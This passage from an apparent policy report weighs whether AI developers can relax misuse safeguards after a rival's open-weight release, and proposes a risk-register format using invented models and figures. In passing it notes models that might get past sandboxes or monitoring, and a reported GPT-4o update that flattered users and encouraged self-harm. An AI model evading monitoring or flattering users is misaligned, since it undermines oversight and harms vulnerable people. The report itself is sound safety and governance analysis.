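Removing the safeguards could even make people safer if it helped defenders enough. The last column of this table shows how much defences would have to improve to offset the extra help to attackers.

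| Share of attackers using the open model (invented example) | Cost per attack prevented, compared with before the release | Cut in every attacker's chance of success needed to justify removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The same | 81% |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 49% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 32% |
| 80% | 5 times | 16% |
| 95% | 20 times | 4% |

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concludes that closed models' hacking abilities should be widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response. Saxe thinks the balance in cybersecurity favours defenders, who greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. Skilled and well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation they want, so AI may change less for them. Open models are only a few months behind, and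 attackers can retrain them to be more useful than closed ones.

The weakest step in Saxe's argument is the claim that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because the developers would monitor and block them. Most of the attackers that investigators publicly documented in 2025 and 2026 used closed models. If good monitoring later drives attackers away from these models, the argument will be stronger. The argument is much less convincing for biology, because defenders can't strengthen people's immune systems as quickly as they can patch software.

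### Vetting and account monitoring

A company can relax safeguards for vetted security professionals and keep them for everyone else. This can provide much of the defensive benefit of removing them for everyone, without giving the same help to the 20 attackers who still use its model. Google DeepMind likewise considers the scope of a deployment, because a small private one may pose much less risk than a large public one.

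Slow vetting is more likely to drive researchers away after an open release, because someone who might once have waited three weeks for approval can now download another model the same afternoon. Large companies can usually prove who they are, but independent researchers and small foreign teams may find it difficult. A lower rating could justify lighter checks for these people, while a higher one could justify more staff to process applications, so that strict checks take less time.

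Account monitoring is easier to justify because it rarely gets in an honest user's way. The developer can use it to learn what attackers are trying to do and to detect a distillation campaign that would help produce the next open model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy, argues that people will probably misuse a model on a small scale first. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice this misuse and withdraw the model before large-scale misuse occurs.

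Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it was getting more than 3 million downloads a month.

Withdrawal is a poor defence if one successful attack would be a catastrophe. A company might learn from small frauds how to prevent a large one, but it has to prevent even the first engineered pandemic. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for strict classifiers in fraud and ordinary hacking than in biology.

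### What "more protective" requires of OpenAI

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets it relax its safeguards only if they remain more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer has released an open model without effective safeguards, almost any safeguards meet this condition.

Suppose the developer in the example weakens its safeguards until they stop only 1% of the 20 attackers who still use its model. These safeguards are more protective than the open model's, which stop nobody, but the expected number of attacks rises by 47%, from 0.338 to 0.498 a year.

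OpenAI's other main condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is much stricter. OpenAI has not defined "meaningfully", but if it meant by more than 5%, the safeguards would still have to stop about 81% of those 20 attackers, compared with 90% before.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the promise to stay more protective but doubts that OpenAI would keep it. The commentary also objects that the policy's ordinary standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, doesn't specify how much protection is enough. OpenAI could solve both problems by publishing a minimum, such as the number of hours a skilled tester must need to get around its safeguards. That minimum would stay the same even if its rivals were careless.

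### Monitoring the developer's own models

The comparison with an open-weight developer is more meaningful for safeguards against misalignment than for safeguards against misuse. Anyone can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, but the developer may still closely monitor what the model does on the developer's own computers. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. To relax those safeguards under the clause, OpenAI would have to show that they were still better than the open-weight developer's internal safeguards, which it can't inspect by downloading the model.

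A company would have little reason to relax these safeguards anyway. In the earlier example of two models that might escape, monitoring one reduced the overall risk almost as much as it would have if the other did not exist. OpenAI also worries that a model able to get past its sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The argument for relaxing safeguards after a rival releases an open model is about misuse, so it doesn't justify cutting this monitoring.

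A company might be tempted to cut back on monitoring, because monitoring uses a lot of computing power and a single lower rating could seem to cover both misuse and misalignment. Separate ratings for the two would prevent this.

### Measures outside the model

The developer's classifiers and account bans no longer affect the 30 attackers in the example who have switched to the open model. A higher rating can still make their attacks less likely to succeed if it leads the developer to work on society's defences.

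One such measure is to give defenders a powerful model before everyone else, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Project Glasswing. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws the new model can exploit before attackers can download something similar. A developer that waits for the open release before contacting defenders leaves them little of that time.

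Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the "Black October" of 2026, when a wave of critical vulnerabilities became public, including PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab, a software development platform. More people began working on fixes, and news reports described emergency responders as strained. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, and expects the number of vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

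It may also be a sign that there are too few people to do the repairs. If so, a developer that sends volunteers a list of 500 flaws could make things worse, at least for a while. The developer would help more by also sending tested fixes, paying for maintainers' time, and starting with the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

For biology, a developer could support the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The developer's tests may show which steps in making a pathogen have become easier with AI, and screening companies could use that information to decide which orders to examine more closely. The developer could also pay for stockpiles of protective equipment or for faster vaccine development, which would help if screening failed.

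OpenAI commits to contributing to pandemic preparedness only when a model reaches Critical in biology. At High, its table of safeguards lists only security and protection against misuse. This division is reasonable while OpenAI controls access to the only model at High. Once an open-weight model reaches High, OpenAI's safeguards can't stop people from misusing it, so its release would be a good reason to start contributing to pandemic preparedness at that level.

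Companies can also warn governments. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This may include the model's characteristics and test results. A developer that has carefully compared its model with an open one would have similar information about both. It should send the results to governments whether or not it relaxes any safeguards, because a health ministry may also change its plans in response to an open model dangerous enough to change the company's decisions.

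Details of what the open-weight model can do are better shared privately. OpenAI's clause requires it to acknowledge publicly that it has adjusted its safeguards, which is good for accountability. But an announcement that named the open-weight model and the dangerous tasks it could do would also tell attackers which model to use. A developer could publicly state which safeguards it had changed and by how much, and give the evidence about the open-weight model only to the authorities and an outside reviewer.

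## What a risk register should record

A developer can give an outside reviewer its evidence about an open model only if it kept that evidence, usually in its risk register, the company's running record of its risks. Many registers hold a single score for each risk, and an open-weight release can make that score misleading whether the company raises or lowers it.

### What an entry normally holds

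*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a template for a cybersecurity risk register. Each entry has a number, a priority, a category and a short description of what could go wrong. It also lists the risk's likelihood and impact, the company's response and its cost, the risk's owner, and the current status.

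A good description traces a risk from its cause to its consequence. In one of NIST's examples, construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, the data centre loses its connection, and the company's financial systems go down.

NIST's template has one assessment of each risk as it stands before any new response. A company can add the residual risk and a target. Assumptions, review dates and the names of the people involved can go in a longer "risk detail record" linked to the entry.

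The international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), distinguishes a risk from the external context in which a company operates. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and usually describes it by its sources, possible events, consequences and likelihood. The external context includes technology, law, politics and trends that affect the company's objectives, so a rival's open-weight release changes that context.

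NIST's register does not record context directly, so the release of an open-weight model could change a risk's score and leave no other trace. But ISO also asks companies to identify risks whose sources they don't control, so a developer can give the open-weight model its own entry.

A company that takes "objectives" to mean only commercial objectives might record a free rival model just as a threat to sales. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and a developer needs that definition for catastrophic misuse.

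### What goes wrong with a single score

In the invented example of 50 attackers, the developer's model adds 0.045 attacks a year before the open release, and the register rates it "low". After the release, an analyst who updates the score with the marginal risk enters 0.018, or "very low". Anyone who reads only the register would think the world had become safer, although the expected number of attacks more than tripled that year.

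Another analyst might enter the total risk instead. The score would jump to "high", and an internal auditor would start looking for a failed safeguard, even though the safeguards still stop 90% of the attackers who try the developer's model.

The confusion can spread upwards, because companies combine lower-level registers into one for the whole enterprise, as a companion report from NIST describes. If the biology team recorded total risk and the hacking team recorded marginal risk, the board would see biology ranked above hacking only because the teams had measured different things.

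A single score also hides failures. Anthropic's rating for known weapons rose in August 2026 because the company had left some of its filters off. In a register with one score, that rise would look the same as one caused by a rival's release, although the two require different responses.

Ordinary risk registers also tend to have a moving baseline. In NIST's cycle, once a company has responded to a risk, the result becomes the current state and the next assessment starts from there. This works well for tracking repairs to a computer network, but a developer that wants to detect baseline drift has to add a fixed figure for comparison.

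### A record in three parts

Few developers publish their registers, so outsiders can't tell how they record a rival's release. Some organisations do publish ratings. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed recent open and closed models in green, yellow or red zones for dangers such as hacking and self-replication. Its ratings take into account the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the enabling capability. A rival's release gives the source of the threat another tool but doesn't change the capability of the developer's own model, so a company that recorded the two separately would know which entry to update.

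The lab also reported that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. A register that allows only one colour per entry would not record that uncertainty.

Much of the record below is established practice. The description, controls, owner and status come from general risk management. Anthropic already analyses the absolute risk from each threat and reports noteworthy changes to its safeguards, and OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any safeguard it adjusts on marginal grounds. The rest is a proposal to show fixed-baseline and marginal figures side by side, give total risk its own entry, and log decisions, including the assumed substitution share and the conditions for reversing each change.

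Suppose the attacks in the example are attempts to shut down a regional power grid. The developer's model is Alder 3, and the open-weight model that matches it is Birch 2.0. The names, dates and figures are all invented. The developer's best guess is that 60% of attackers use Birch, but it considers anything from 40% to 80% plausible.

| Field | Entry for the developer's own model |
|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker gets technical help from Alder 3 |
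| Event | The attacker takes over the grid's control systems |
| Consequence | A region loses power for days, and people die |
| Safeguards | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring, which together stop 90% of attackers |
| Fixed baseline | No AI models; other tools and defences as of 1 January 2026 |
| Fixed-baseline risk | 0.45 attacks a year without safeguards (high); 0.045 with them (low) |
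| Marginal risk on 1 November 2026 | 0.45 without safeguards (high); 0.045 with them (low) |
| Marginal risk on 23 November 2026 | 0.18 without safeguards (high); 0.018 with them (very low; range 0.009–0.027) |
| Reason for the change | Release of Birch 2.0 on 2 November; no change to Alder or its safeguards |
| Owner | Head of safeguards |
| Next review | 23 February 2027, or before any upgrade to Alder |

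The row for 23 November shows that the "very low" rating depends on the safeguards. The range shows that the rating could also easily change. If fewer than about 56% of attackers used Birch, the marginal risk would be "low".

| Field | Entry for the external environment |
|---|---|
| Cause | Anyone can download Birch 2.0, which matches Alder 3 at this kind of attack and has no working safeguards |
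| Event and consequence | As in the entry for Alder |
| Total risk on 1 November 2026 | 0.095 attacks a year (low) |
| Total risk on 23 November 2026 | 0.338 attacks a year (high; range 0.257–0.419) |
| Total risk without Alder | 0.32 attacks a year (range 0.23–0.41) |
| What the company can do | Give grid operators early access to its next model, pay for repairs to control software, and warn the government |
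| What it cannot do | Recall Birch or restore its refusals |
| Owner | Chief risk officer |
| Status | Board informed on 25 November |
| Next review | 23 December 2026, then monthly |

To prevent double counting, the external entry gives the total with and without Alder. The 0.338 already includes the 0.018 that Alder adds, so someone compiling a company-wide figure should add 0.018 to 0.32, not to 0.338.

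The decision log lists safeguards that the company weakens because of the open release. Suppose the safeguards team wants to narrow Alder's hacking classifier, which blocks many legitimate security engineers. The company does not allow any such change to increase total risk by more than 5%.

The team first proposes a version that would stop 85% of attackers instead of 90%. Total risk would rise by 2.7% if 60% of attackers used Birch, but by 5.3% if only 40% did. The board turns it down and approves a version that stops 87%.

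| Field | Decision log |
|---|---|
| Change | Narrower hacking classifier on Alder 3; all safeguards together stop 87% of attackers, down from 90% |
| Benefit | Wrongly blocked requests fall from 4,000 to 3,000 a week |
| Baseline and date | The world with Birch 2.0 available, 23 November 2026 |
| Open model compared | Birch 2.0, downloaded on 3 November, with refusals removed and extra training in hacking |
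| Parity limit, set before testing | Birch no more than 5 percentage points behind |
| Parity in finding flaws | Birch 1 point ahead (95% interval: 3 behind to 5 ahead) |
| Parity in writing exploits | Birch 1 point behind (4 behind to 2 ahead) |
| Parity in long network attacks | Birch level (4 behind to 4 ahead) |
| Parity in biology | Not tested, so no change to biological safeguards |
| Share of attackers using Birch | 60% (range 40–80%); staff estimate, with no direct measurement |
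| Effect on total risk | Up 1.6%, from 0.338 to 0.343 attacks a year; up 3.2% if the share is 40% |
| Approval | Board, 4 December 2026; the head of safeguards disagreed, because the share could be below 40% |
| Conditions for reversal | The share may be below 26%; new tests put Birch outside the parity limit; the safeguards stop fewer than 87% of attackers; or the company upgrades Alder |

The company then has to update the entry for Alder. Its fixed-baseline risk rises from 0.045 to 0.059 attacks a year, and its marginal risk from 0.018 to 0.023. This raises the marginal rating from "very low" to "low", so the rating that made the change look harmless no longer applies.

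### What makes the record checkable

These fields let someone who was not involved in the decision find a mistake in it:

- **The baseline and its date.** A reviewer can see whether a rating fell because the model changed or because someone moved the baseline.
- **The open model and its exact version.** A reviewer can download the same weights and repeat the tests, even years later. The company should keep its own copy and a digital fingerprint of the file, because many modified versions may circulate under similar names.
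- **The evidence of parity in each domain.** A gap in the evidence should be as visible as a result. In the log above, the line on biology stops anyone from citing the hacking tests to relax a different safeguard.
- **The assumed substitution share.** This is probably the weakest number in the record, so the company should give its source and a range.
- **The people who approved the change and anyone who disagreed.** A later reviewer can ask the head of safeguards what evidence pointed to a lower share.
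- **The conditions for reversal.** If the company sets these in advance, the staff who approved the change don't have to decide later whether the new evidence is bad enough to admit a mistake.

The example uses a threshold of 26% because, at that share, the narrower classifier would increase total risk by almost exactly 5%, the company's limit. A calculated threshold is better than a promise to "monitor the situation" because a reviewer can tell whether the company has crossed it.

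### Who should own the external entry

ISO describes risk owners as people with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. Nobody at the company has authority over Birch, so the owner of the external entry can only be accountable for keeping it accurate and carrying out the company's response. If no response reduces a risk enough, ISO still recommends recording the risk and keeping it under review.

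The product team would be a poor choice of owner, because it gains from looser safeguards and so from a high estimate of the substitution share. The head of safeguards already owns the entry for Alder, and a rise in total risk could look like a failure of that person's work. The chief risk officer, or someone equally independent of product launches, would be a better choice, and staff who track misuse can supply the evidence. The company shouldn't penalise the owner when total risk rises, or the owner may start to understate it.

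The entry should go to the board at least every quarter, and within a week if either of these happens:

- total risk moves into a higher band
- an open-weight model reaches parity in a domain where the company's own model has crossed a capability threshold.

The board can pay for defences outside the company and reconsider the release of the next model, though it can't withdraw the open model. The company should also need the board's approval to weaken any safeguard on the basis of marginal risk. This is somewhat stricter than Anthropic's rule, which requires the board's approval only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

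### How the record could affect liability

A detailed register can become evidence against the company that keeps it. As Williams and colleagues warn, a company that weakens a safeguard because of a competitor would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. The decision log makes that argument even harder, because it includes an estimate of how many more attacks the change would allow.

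Foreseeability is only part of a negligence case, though. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose a patient's pulmonary embolism, but that this had not caused the patient's death, so her family lost. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court confirmed that in most cases a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its negligence. An AI developer sued for negligence would naturally argue that the attacker could have used the open model anyway.

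Williams and colleagues' analogy of the five asbestos mines shows how that defence might fail. Exposure at any two mines was enough to cause mesothelioma, so four of the five would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease. No mine could have prevented it alone, but some courts would still hold every mine liable.

The law does have such rules, but they are narrower than the analogy may suggest. The best known comes from a 1920 case about a fire for which a railway was responsible. The court treated the railway as a cause of the damage even though another fire would have done all of it, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a research centre at Harvard. The Massachusetts court accepts this exception but calls such cases "exceedingly rare".

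In the mining example, no single mine's exposure is enough to cause the disease, so a court would have to apply the rule to pairs of mines. Virginia's courts might refuse because, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Virginia Supreme Court rejects asbestos lawsuit* (2013), mesothelioma claimants there have to show that an exposure was "sufficient" to have caused the disease.

In real asbestos cases, the problem is usually that nobody can tell whose asbestos caused the disease. British law is especially strict about mesothelioma. The UK Supreme Court explained in 2011 that anyone who wrongfully exposes a victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust, and so materially increases the risk, is jointly and severally liable, which means each may have to pay for all the damage. The consequences are "draconian" for an employer responsible for only a small part of the exposure, according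 to a summary of the case at The National Archives (2011).

Courts can also divide the damages. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man with lung cancer had worked for six employers who exposed him to asbestos. The trial judge made each employer pay in proportion to how much it had increased his risk. A court that took this approach to AI would need figures much like those in the register.

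Texas is less strict. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corp* (2014), its Supreme Court did not require a mesothelioma victim's family to meet the but-for test, but the family lost because their evidence of causation was insufficient. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, explains that a trivial contribution does not bring liability. Its example is a product that more than doubles the risk of a disease when another source multiplies that risk by 10,000. In this report's invented example, Birch adds 0.243 attacks a year and Alder 0.018, a ratio of 13.5 to 1, so a court might not consider Alder's share trivial.

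None of these cases involved AI, and courts may not extend them to it. Weigand (2019), in *Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, argues that asbestos cases are unique because the disease takes so long to appear and nobody can easily determine how much each product contributed. Creedon and Gazda (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, report that the Massachusetts court later dropped its looser test for cases with several causes, except those about toxic substances. If a closed developer's logs showed exactly how its model helped an attacker, as they might, a court would have less reason to relax the ordinary test.

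However, the developer could be liable even under the ordinary test. With its original safeguards, Alder helps five of the 50 attackers. Three of the five also use Birch, so either model would have been enough, as with the two fires. The other two don't use Birch, and Alder raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If one of them succeeds, there is a 90% chance that the attack would have failed without Alder.

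The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, notes in a draft that courts have generally let a jury consider whether a substance caused someone's disease if exposure more than doubles the rate. Alder multiplies these two attackers' chance of success by ten. The company would struggle to argue that the attackers would have used Birch anyway, because its own register assumes that 40% of attackers don't. A claimant would still have to prove that the company was negligent and persuade the court to hold it responsible for a criminal's act.

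If the company wrote less down, as a lawyer might therefore advise, its test results and emails would still show what it knew, but it would have trouble showing that it had considered the danger and set a limit. Keeping the log is still a legal risk, because a claimant's lawyer could tell a jury that the board had accepted one more expected attack every 185 years in exchange for 1,000 fewer wrongly blocked requests a week. Directors should be prepared to defend that trade-off in court before they approve it.
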